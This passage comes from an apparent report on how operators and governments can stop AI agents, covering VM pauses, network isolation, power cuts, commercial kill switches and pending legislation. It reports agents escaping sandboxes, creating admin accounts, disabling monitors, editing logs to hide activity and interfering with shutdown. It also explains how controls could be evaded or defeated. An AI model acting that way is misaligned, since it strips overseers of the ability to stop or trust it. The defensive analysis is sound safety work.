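An automatic trigger acts in seconds, works at weekends and isn't affected by how a manager might react. People are slower but can use context that a monitor lacks, such as a colleague's message that a strange burst of traffic is a planned test. They also tend to err towards letting an expensive run continue, because they would have to explain the cost of stopping it but usually aren't questioned for leaving it running.

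Automatic systems also make mistakes, both missing real emergencies and raising false alarms. Anthropic tested the monitoring for its model Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only 8 every time. Repeating the same check would not help with those 20, which require a different kind of monitor or a person who notices something odd. Newer monitors may do better, but an operator shouldn't let automatic triggers replace the staff who can order a stop.

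False alarms are a problem mainly because there can be so many of them. If a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. Operators can't cut the hall's power for each one. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would take 50 hours of work a day, and reviewers would soon start dismissing alarms without looking. Automatically pausing only the flagged session would interrupt 100 sessions out of a million, which most operators could easily accept.

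Who or what can trigger a stop should depend on how much it shuts down. A monitor can pause a single session or run without human approval. If several runs set off alarms at once, or an agent reaches a system outside its sandbox, an automatic system can isolate the network and page someone. A person should normally decide whether to cut power to a hall, but if nobody answers the page and isolation has visibly failed, the power should be cut by default.

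### Thresholds agreed beforehand

Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges both stop automatically at limits that people set in calmer conditions. In a common reactor design, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. An emergency shutdown, called a scram, cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Sensors trigger a scram when the reactor's power, pressure or another measurement passes a fixed limit, typically once two of four independent channels detect this. Operators can also scram the reactor by hand without first proving that it is in danger.

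US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. These circuit breakers tripped four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide whether the falls were justified, and traders knew in advance how long each pause would last.

AI operators have no single measurement like pressure or a share index, but some events are clear enough to serve as limits:

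- an agent reaches the internet from a sandbox that should have no access
- an agent creates an administrator account
- agents on separate tasks exchange messages through a channel that nobody gave them

All three had happened at OpenAI before 11 July, and staff had seen evidence of each. If any one of them had triggered a mandatory stop, with no restart until someone explained the cause, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had no decision to make. OpenAI is now writing escalation triggers for largely the same events, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It now concedes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, whereas it wrote "could have" in its technical report.

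Such limits will cause false trips, since a misconfigured network can give an agent internet access that it never sought. Unlike steam pressure in a reactor, an agent might also learn where the limit is, and could stay just below it or tamper with the sensor. The operator should therefore keep some triggers secret, measure the most important events on equipment the agents can't reach, and let a person stop the system even when no limit has been crossed.

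## Whether stopping virtual machines is enough

The usual first step in stopping an agent is to stop the virtual machines (VMs) it runs on. An administrator can do this remotely in seconds, without disrupting other people's work, and can undo it if the alarm was false. This is enough for most agents. It fails when the agent has something running where the command doesn't reach, or when it has compromised the software that carries out the command.

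### Pausing, stopping and deleting

When a hypervisor pauses a VM, it stops giving that VM any processor time, so the programs inside can't run, whether or not they cooperate. The VM's memory stays as it was, including the harness's record of its work and any passwords it was using. Investigators can copy that memory. If the alarm was false, the administrator resumes the VM and the work carries on.

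An administrator can stop a VM in two ways. An orderly stop signals the operating system inside the VM to close its programs and shut down, so it relies on software the agent may have altered. A forced stop ends the VM immediately, like unplugging a physical computer. This erases the VM's memory but leaves its disk.

Deleting a VM is a poor first step because it usually removes the disk as well, which destroys evidence. It is also no safer than a forced stop, since anyone with the original template can create an identical VM within minutes.

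Pausing works less well on the machines that run the model, because the GPUs may finish calculations they have already received and many hypervisors can't save the memory of a GPU assigned directly to a VM. The harness is easier to pause, and it usually has a better record of what the agent did.

Pausing is also very cheap. If a pause costs $1,000 in staff time and delayed work and would avert half of a $1 billion harm, then by the earlier rule it is worth doing once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 500,000. If it would avert only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold is still 1 in 10,000. A decision that costs so little doesn't need a long discussion. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, says someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting".

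Even an instant pause can come too late. Vallas, in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, describes an agent that wiped a company's entire customer database and its backups in nine seconds, using a credential that allowed far more than its task needed. Vallas works for a company that sells physical disconnection, and he argues that software shouldn't be the last barrier between an agent and critical systems. But nobody could have reached a physical switch in nine seconds either, so the case is better evidence for giving agents narrower permissions.

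Assuming staff act in time, stopping the VMs is enough if:

- staff know every machine the agent uses
- the hypervisor and control plane carry out the order and report the result correctly
- nothing restarts the machines automatically
- no copy, credential or delegated job survives elsewhere

### Machines missing from the list

Staff can't stop a VM they don't know about. In the earlier example, a software company rented one VM in Dublin for its agent. If the company also gave the agent an account for starting test machines, there might be six VMs by the time of the alarm. Even on its own machines, OpenAI needed nine days in July 2026 to find one remaining version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack.

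A machine missing from the list usually comes to light when the agent stays active after every listed VM has stopped. Staff can also check the inference servers, because a harness has to contact a model. If the control plane lists 200 VMs for agents and the inference servers receive requests from 203 addresses, at least three machines are missing from the list. Charges for machines that no team recognises are another clue. Staff can run these checks every day, long before an emergency.

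When 30 agents share one account, it is harder to tell whether suspicious activity continues because staff stopped the wrong agent or because a machine was missing from their list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises giving every agent its own identity. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, staff can then tell which agent did something odd at 2 a.m. and switch that one off. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly recommends that companies list all their agents, divide them into small groups and assign an identity to each agent's workload, so that staff can revoke its access separately.

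The list is also easier to maintain if agents can't reach much. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk tasks. Frontier developers can't keep to low-risk tasks when they test what their most capable models can do, so they depend more on an accurate list.

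### A management layer that may be compromised

An order to stop a virtual machine (VM) passes from the administrator's console to the control plane, then to the hypervisor on a particular server. If the agent has compromised the hypervisor, staff can no longer trust what it reports about the VMs on that server, but they can unplug the server. A compromised control plane is much worse, because it may manage thousands of servers in several buildings. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down during tests.

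This failure may not show on the console, so staff need to check the result on equipment that the control plane doesn't manage. A server with eight GPUs might draw 10 kilowatts when busy and 3 when idle, so a separate power meter can show whether a model has stopped computing. A meter is much less useful for a harness, which may use only a few watts on a server it shares with dozens of other VMs. The traffic counters on an independently managed network switch are a better check in that case.

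Other signs are easier to see:

- an administrator account that nobody remembers creating
- a gap in the logs
- a VM that starts or stops without an order
- a member of staff whose password no longer works

Each can have an innocent cause, but staff can't rule out a compromise by checking the same console. The danger is worth planning for, because OpenAI's agents gained full control of an underlying server on 19 July.

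Separating the parts makes such a compromise less likely. The NCSC advises operators to keep agents, supporting infrastructure and inference services apart where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, by the journalist Graham Turner, adds that the agency grades how well operators isolate an agent's computing, from a shared machine with no isolation at the lowest level to dedicated hardware at the highest. An agent that breaks out of its VM on dedicated hardware can interfere with much less.

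Chip makers are also moving some controls onto separate processors. NVIDIA says every compute and storage system on its Vera Rubin platform contains a BlueField-4 security processor. In principle, such a processor could block a server's network traffic even if the agent had compromised the hypervisor on the main chips. However, management software controls the processor, and an agent with access to that software might be able to remove the block.

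### Software that restarts what staff have stopped

Data centres use self-healing software to keep services running when machines fail. An engineer specifies how many copies of a program should run, say 20. A controller regularly counts the healthy ones and starts replacements for any that are missing. It replaces a virtual machine that an administrator has stopped because of danger just as it would replace one that had crashed.

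Suppose staff stop one of the 20 VMs every ten seconds, and the controller replaces each one after a minute. By the time they stop the seventh, the controller has replaced the first, so only about six are ever down at once, however long staff continue.

Each replacement VM may collect new credentials, fetch the unfinished task from a queue and continue from the last saved record. Pausing a VM doesn't avoid the problem, because a paused VM can't answer the controller's health checks, and some controllers delete a VM that doesn't respond and create a new one. The operator then loses the paused VM's memory, which it meant to preserve, and the agent starts running again.

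After staff order the machines to stop, the number of healthy machines on a dashboard dips and then returns to 20. If the dashboard shows only this total, the warning disappears and the recovery looks like good news. Start times are more informative, because a machine that started a minute after the stop order is almost certainly a replacement.

Staff should therefore set the required number to zero, or switch off the controller, before they stop the VMs or in the same command. Even that change may not last, because many companies keep their settings in a central file, and a deployment tool regularly restores any setting that differs from it. An administrator might set the number to zero at 14:00 and find 20 machines running again at 14:10. Other software may move the work to another region, or return an unfinished task to the queue for any free machine to pick up.

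These tools all work as designed, and an operator that has paid for high availability will have more of them. One solution is a "do not restart" list that every tool has to check and the agent can't change. Another is to refuse the agent's requests to the model, as OpenAI's Control Room does. A replacement machine working on the same blocked job would then start normally but get no responses from the model.

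### Work that continues elsewhere

The agent may already have sent instructions or programs to systems that the operator doesn't run. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction, which stopping the agent may not cancel. If the agent submitted the payment at 13:55 for processing at 17:00, and staff stop the VM at 14:00, the money still leaves the account unless somebody calls the bank within three hours. The same applies to a scheduled email or a program waiting in another company's queue.

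Credentials can outlast the VM too. Many systems issue temporary credentials with a fixed lifetime, and the services that accept them may check only the expiry time. If a credential lasts 12 hours, anyone who has a copy may be able to use it for up to 12 hours after staff disable the account behind it. Staff who act at 14:00 may therefore have to watch for misuse until 02:00 the next day.

The NCSC recommends giving agents' credentials the shortest workable lifetime, Turner reports. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that short-lived credentials keep agents from running forever. The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, a server between the agent and the outside world, could add the credentials to each request. The agent then never holds them, and staff can end its access by switching off the proxy.

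The operator's own screens don't show work that continues elsewhere. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard could suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The first sign may come from outside, such as from a customer who receives an odd email or a company that reports a strange login. For that reason, the NCSC wants operators to make their agents' traffic easy for others to trace back to the operator. Staff also need to go through the agent's logs and check what each outside service has received and whether it has finished processing it.

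### Cutting the link to the model

The NCSC published *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* on 20 August 2026 as interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. It is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and says they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. According to Turner, the NCSC adds that stopping the AI process alone may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its communication with the infrastructure that runs its model.

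Each of these additional cuts makes up for a different failure. In the Dublin example, blocking the VM's network access prevents the harness from sending more commands to Frankfurt, even if the order to stop the VM fails. Setting the inference servers in Texas to reject the company's requests works even if the harness is on a machine that nobody has found, provided the harness uses the company's account.

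But a harness can switch to another provider's model, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today, so whether cutting the link to one provider is enough depends on what else the harness can reach. The NCSC's four levels of network restriction, which Heaton lists, are a good guide to this:

| Level | What the agent can reach | Effect of cutting its link to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | The harness can switch to any provider that accepts it |
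| 2 | An approved list of destinations | The harness can switch only if another provider is on the list |
| 3 | Only the model's own service | The agent has no model and no other outside connection |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running in the sandbox | There is no outside link to cut, so staff must stop the machines |

Level 3 suits an emergency stop best, because a single cut ends an agent's access to both the model and the outside world. But many useful agents can't work under it because they have to reach other services. A company that needs level 2 can leave other AI providers off the list of permitted services and send all model requests through one gateway that staff can close.

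Nguyen compares models to replaceable actors on a stage, which probably understates how much the model matters. A different model given the same task and record may behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents taking harmful actions against real people and organisations during its tests. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that most of this activity involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, with only a couple of cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may partly reflect how often AISI tested each model. Still, an operator can't count on a replacement model to refuse, particularly if the harmful instructions are in the harness.

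### Kill switches on sale

Security companies now sell several of these stops together. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch can terminate an agent on the machine where it runs, prevent it from relaunching and cut its access to the corporate network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Blocking the relaunch matters most because self-healing software can otherwise restart the agent.

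The kill switch is part of Falcon Guardian, which CrowdStrike (2026) introduced in September. It works from the endpoint, the laptop or other device on which the agent runs, so it can't terminate a harness on a machine without CrowdStrike's software. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* reports that the software lists both approved and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS. That would help a company whose staff install agents on their laptops. But most cloud servers run Linux, so a buyer with agents in rented VMs should ask whether the switch works there.

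Nvidia launched a rival approach, Sentry, on 28 September. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that leave their boundaries. Neither product is a universal switch. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which tracks agents, calls such a switch "near impossible to implement today". He advises companies to control their own agents and to use ordinary security tools to defend against everyone else's.

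Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raised a more practical objection, telling Cybernews that "the hard part isn't stopping an agent" but knowing which one to stop, doing it in time and proving afterwards what it did. The events of July support him, since OpenAI had the means to stop its agents long before it understood what they were doing.

His objection is weaker when a stop costs little. Suppose an alarm points to an account that 25 agents share, and finding the dangerous one will take 20 minutes. Staff can pause all 25 within seconds and release each one as they clear it. At $1,000 per agent, the 24 unnecessary pauses cost $24,000, which is far less than the cost of letting a dangerous agent run for 20 minutes. Identifying the agent matters much more when staff can stop it only by shutting down a hall full of other people's work. Pausing the whole group also fails if no alarm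 sounds, or if the dangerous agent is one that nobody has listed.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The table compares the main options. The speeds are typical ones, counted from the moment somebody gives the order.

| Method | Speed | Reach | What staff must trust | Evidence kept | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping VMs | Seconds; longer for an orderly stop | Known VMs | Hypervisor and control plane | Disks, and memory if paused | The model, and work sent elsewhere |
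| Isolating the network | Seconds by software; minutes by pulling cables | Everything behind the cut | The firewall, or only a complete list of cables | Disks and memory | Programs behind the cut, and anything already outside |
| Revoking credentials | Seconds to hours | Services that accept those credentials | The login system | Disks and memory | The agent, and any access gained another way |
| Stopping inference servers | Seconds to minutes | Every agent using the model there | The servers' management software | The harness's disk and memory | The harness, which may find another model |
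| Cutting power | About a second | Everything in the power zone | Breakers and wiring | Disks | Copies and jobs in other buildings |

The evidence is less safe when the agent keeps running. ICAEW reports that in AISI's tests, after somebody raised the alarm, agents edited earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent cut off from the network or stripped of its credentials could still do this on its own machine, but a paused one couldn't. The NCSC wants operators to keep logs in a form that nobody can alter, where possible.

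Combining two methods helps little if they usually fail for the same reason. Suppose pausing the VMs fails 10 per cent of the time, and so does isolating the network. If the failures are independent, both methods fail 1 per cent of the time. But if both commands go through the same control plane, and a compromised control plane accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, both fail about 8 per cent of the time. An operator would gain more from giving the firewall its own management system than from adding a third command to the same control plane.

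### Three cases

Whether to cut the power as well depends on how likely the software stop is to fail and how much harm a successful stop could still prevent. In the earlier example a power cut cost $5 million. Suppose staff have already tried the software stop, which costs very little. Cutting the power is then worthwhile if:

**p × q × V > $5 million**

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, q is the probability that the software stop has failed, and V is the harm a successful stop would prevent. The values below are assumptions.

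| Where the agent may be | V | q | Cut the power when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on known machines | $500 million | 0.5% | Never worthwhile |
| In the management layer | $500 million | 50% | 2% |
| On outside machines or accounts | $20 million | 10% | Never worthwhile |

Suppose an agent is confined to known machines, and its harness in Dublin starts opening files unrelated to its task. The harness runs in one VM and can reach only the model and the code host, and the control plane shows no sign of tampering. Within a minute, staff turn off automatic restarts, pause the VM and block its access to the model. They check that the inference servers have received no more requests from it and that the network switch shows no traffic. They then ask the code host in Frankfurt to stop any program the agent started there. Cutting the power would add almost nothing, and it would erase the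 memory and shut down other customers' workloads.

Staff can't rely on a software stop if the agent may have reached the management layer. Suppose they find an administrator account that nobody created. They order 40 inference servers to stop, and the console shows all 40 as stopped, but the rack meters show six still drawing close to full power. The cause may be harmless, such as a console fault, but staff can't use the suspect software to find out. A power cut is most useful in this situation because it doesn't depend on that software. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the software stop has failed, a 2 per cent chance of real danger is enough to justify cutting the power.

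Staff should first consider pulling the network cables. Like a power cut, this doesn't depend on the management layer, but it keeps the memory intact and costs about a tenth as much. In the earlier example, a power cut cost $4.5 million more than isolation and averted another $100 million of harm. A 50 per cent chance that the software stop has failed halves that extra benefit, so cutting the power is the better choice only when the probability of real danger is above 9 per cent. The threshold is lower if staff aren't sure they have found every cable. They should also cut the power sooner if the agent can do serious damage inside the building, for example by destroying records.

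If the control plane runs in another hall, it can start the same work elsewhere after the inference servers lose power. Staff also need to shut down the servers that run the control plane, or disconnect them from every other site they control. A site-wide switch may cut power to all of these servers in one building, but a cloud provider's control plane usually runs in several.

In the third case, the agent has copies or accounts outside. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, AISI recorded 19 instances across 10 test runs of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. ICAEW reports that some agents considered creating new accounts to continue their work, and some shared accounts and files with other agents. AISI had turned off the usual safeguards and left internet access open, so the results don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they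 do show that an operator should look for outside accounts before declaring an incident over.

Stopping the VMs is still worthwhile, because it prevents the agent from creating more copies from there. But once the VMs have stopped, cutting the power does nothing to the copies that already exist. Even if the software stop were certain to have failed, a power cut would be worthwhile only above 25 per cent, because the operator can still prevent so little of the harm at its own site. Cutting the power could also make the search harder, because it would erase the memory of a paused harness, which may hold the addresses and passwords of the outside accounts.

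The operator's time is better spent finding those accounts, revoking every credential the agent could have used, and asking other companies to shut down whatever it left on their machines. Copies are harder to reach on machines whose owners are unknown or unwilling to help. Gruetzemacher, writing about catastrophic incidents, warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once people relax the restrictions. The scenario is theoretical, but it is a good reason to keep the blocks in place after the last visible copy has stopped.

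## When the operator does not act

An operator may refuse to stop its agent, be unreachable, or not know that anything is wrong. Someone outside the company then has to force the shutdown. In a Brown University white paper published on 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system. They say that if private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

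### Six steps to a power cut

The white paper ranks the possible responses from the mildest to the most drastic and explains how each could fail.

| Step | Who has to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
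| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, the building's owner | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

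A hard off switch belongs to step 4 because the data-centre operator controls it. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response, but it isn't necessarily the most certain to work.

Officials might need the last step for four reasons. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to because the system is acting on its own. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four, for example by deceiving the staff who would order a stop, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent events that rarely coincide. This is mostly a forecast, although OpenAI's agents had already turned off alerts and removed a monitor in October.

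Forcing a building off the internet is also hard, because a large site may have connections through many companies. If ten companies each have a 95 per cent chance of complying within an hour, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 per cent. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but an escaped AI agent doesn't clearly count as either.

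### An agent on rented machines

In the white paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, whose owner rents space, power and cooling to many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs.

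The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the hardware, so the developer can't stop this agent. The firm could stop it but sees nothing unusual in its logs. The building's owner controls the breakers but has no reason to suspect anything. If the victims traced the attack to the building, staff there could use a hard off switch within seconds, but they would be cutting off a paying customer because of a stranger's claim. They would probably want a court order first, if only to protect themselves from a lawsuit.

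In an emergency, a US judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Suppose lawyers need four hours to collect sworn evidence, two to write the request, one to get a decision and one to deliver the order. In those eight hours, an agent could send out 3.6 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, enough for more than three copies of a one-terabyte model. But in the white paper's example, the agent has already been active for weeks, so finding it sooner would help more than getting the order faster.

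Whoever issues a shutdown order also needs to know where the agent is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Colgan and colleagues list five failure modes that could defeat a shutdown order, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power and legal uncertainty. They accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order.

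### Cutting the grid from outside

A utility can disconnect a data centre at its own substation, but backup power would keep the chips computing. If the site had enough diesel for 48 hours, an AI agent with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could send out about 22 terabytes before the fuel ran out. Officials would also have to stop fuel deliveries. A site with its own gas turbines could run for as long as the pipeline supplied it, so officials would need a second order requiring the gas company to cut off the supply.

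Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires some large data centres to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power remotely during "firm load shed", the forced blackouts that a grid operator orders when there isn't enough electricity. The requirement covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after the end of 2025. Its purpose is to share out a shortage, and the law gives no official the power to disconnect a site because of what its chips are computing. The law also lets the grid operator tell large sites to switch to their own generators in an energy emergency, which relieves the grid but keeps the computers on.

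The Texas law shows that a state can make remote disconnection a condition of joining the grid. A legislature could require the remote signal to also open the breakers downstream of the generators. But that would give the switch an outside connection, which a hard off switch should avoid. A safer rule would require the operator to install the switch and would let an official with a valid order come to the site and have staff press it. This is slower and depends on someone letting the official in.

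### What a government order achieved in June 2026

The US government has already used export controls to get a company to take its most advanced models offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models late that evening. It cut off every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, probably because it couldn't sort its users by nationality overnight. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

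This is good evidence that an order can work fast when the company obeys. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the company refused or had lost control of its own systems. The order also dealt with who could use the models, so Anthropic could comply without cutting power to any chips.

### Who must have a switch, and who may order its use

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training any model at a cost of more than $100 million. The shutdown would have covered training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using for such models. The bill did not let any official trigger a shutdown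 directly, although the state's attorney general could have gone to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The law California passed a year later, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the government order a shutdown. It covers companies that sell access to an AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system's computing cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Those companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered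 incident" had occurred. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would then check, inspecting the site if necessary.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The request wouldn't suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary didn't reply within five days.

Defying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day in fines. If its model earned more than $7.3 billion a year, it would make more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it comply. Other violations, such as having no way to shut the system down, could cost up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is probably enough to make a company build the switch.

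The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Its sponsors cited that attack in its favour, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the agents got out. The breach may also fall outside the bill because an unreleased research model did most of the damage, while the bill is about systems that a company makes available to others.

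In other respects the definition is very broad. It includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, or hides an action from a monitor. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). That could count as a covered incident if it happened outside a test. According to the same article, a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which the OpenAI incident would hardly meet. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, though, so a minor incident shouldn't lead to a full shutdown.

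Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown decision to the companies, so it would do nothing about an operator that has a switch and won't use it. Kennedy said that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch, which the company and not the government would operate, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. Senator Rand Paul objected, so the bill did not get a vote on its merits.

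Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could apply to a model still in training, unlike a rule about customer access. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model's release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go furthest, with a ban on AI "superintelligence". Companies that broke it could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

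Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or medicine, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The Act doesn't specify how the button should work, and for a medical device, suddenly cutting the power might be unsafe. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the market, but the Act largely exempts testing done before a model reaches the market.

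| Rule | Who must have a switch | Who may order a stop | Status | Physical power cut required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the costliest models, and large computing clusters | The company, or a court | Vetoed in September 2024 | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies selling access to costly models | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | No |
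| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | The company | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | None in Kennedy's description |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits rather than a switch | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | None in published summaries |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | Law, but postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others | No |
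| Texas SB 6 | New electricity users of 75 megawatts or more | The utility, during a power shortage | In force | Yes, but only from the grid |

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of the bills that haven't passed by then will lapse.

None of the AI rules clearly requires anyone to be able to cut the power. A company could satisfy the AI Kill Switch Act with software like OpenAI's Control Room, which stops only the models that request its permission. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The simplest fix would be to require the shutdown capability to work even when the software that runs on the AI hardware, and the software that manages that hardware, can't be trusted. Lawmakers wouldn't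 have to specify a breaker, although that would be the obvious way to comply.

### The case against a compulsory switch

Senator Paul thinks Congress should understand the technology before it imposes broad requirements. He argued that an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his own bill imperfect but necessary.

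Paul's objection is stronger against Kennedy's broad description than against the House bill, whose cost and revenue limits exclude a doctor's prescription software. But that software may run on a large model that the bill covers, and would then stop working if the government shut the model down. The American Security Project, a Washington research organisation, argues in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that keeping compute running is now a national security priority because interruptions inside data centres can endanger vital national functions. The House bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether users could be moved to a backup or an earlier model. A fallback helps only if the hospital or agency has arranged and tested it beforehand.

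Officials may also act on a false alarm. In November 2026 technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation at the FAA and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase.

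Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Mullin would decide whether to order a shutdown. His remaining 2 per cent of doubt is above the 1 per cent threshold in the earlier example of a $5 million power cut, but that threshold applies only if staff know which hall to switch off. In November nobody had identified an AI system to stop. A law could guard against this mistake by requiring the order to name a system and the evidence against it. It could also require a judge to review the order within a day or two, while the shutdown remained in force.

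A president could also misuse the power, for instance by shutting down a company that had criticised the government. Review by the same department that gave the order offers little protection, and an appeals court might take weeks, so early review by a judge would help here too. Keeping the switch in the company's hands, as Kennedy proposes, removes this danger but leaves no remedy if the company won't act.

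President Trump made a more basic objection in September, saying that existing authorities already give the government adequate tools. The export-control order supports his view where a company cooperates, but it doesn't address the case that concerns Colgan and colleagues, in which nobody does. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

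Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the common concern that models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that they have already been caught trying all three. Putting the switch out of the model's reach solves only the last problem. The other two are reasons to shut a model down early, which is hard when the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident.

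### Chips that need a licence

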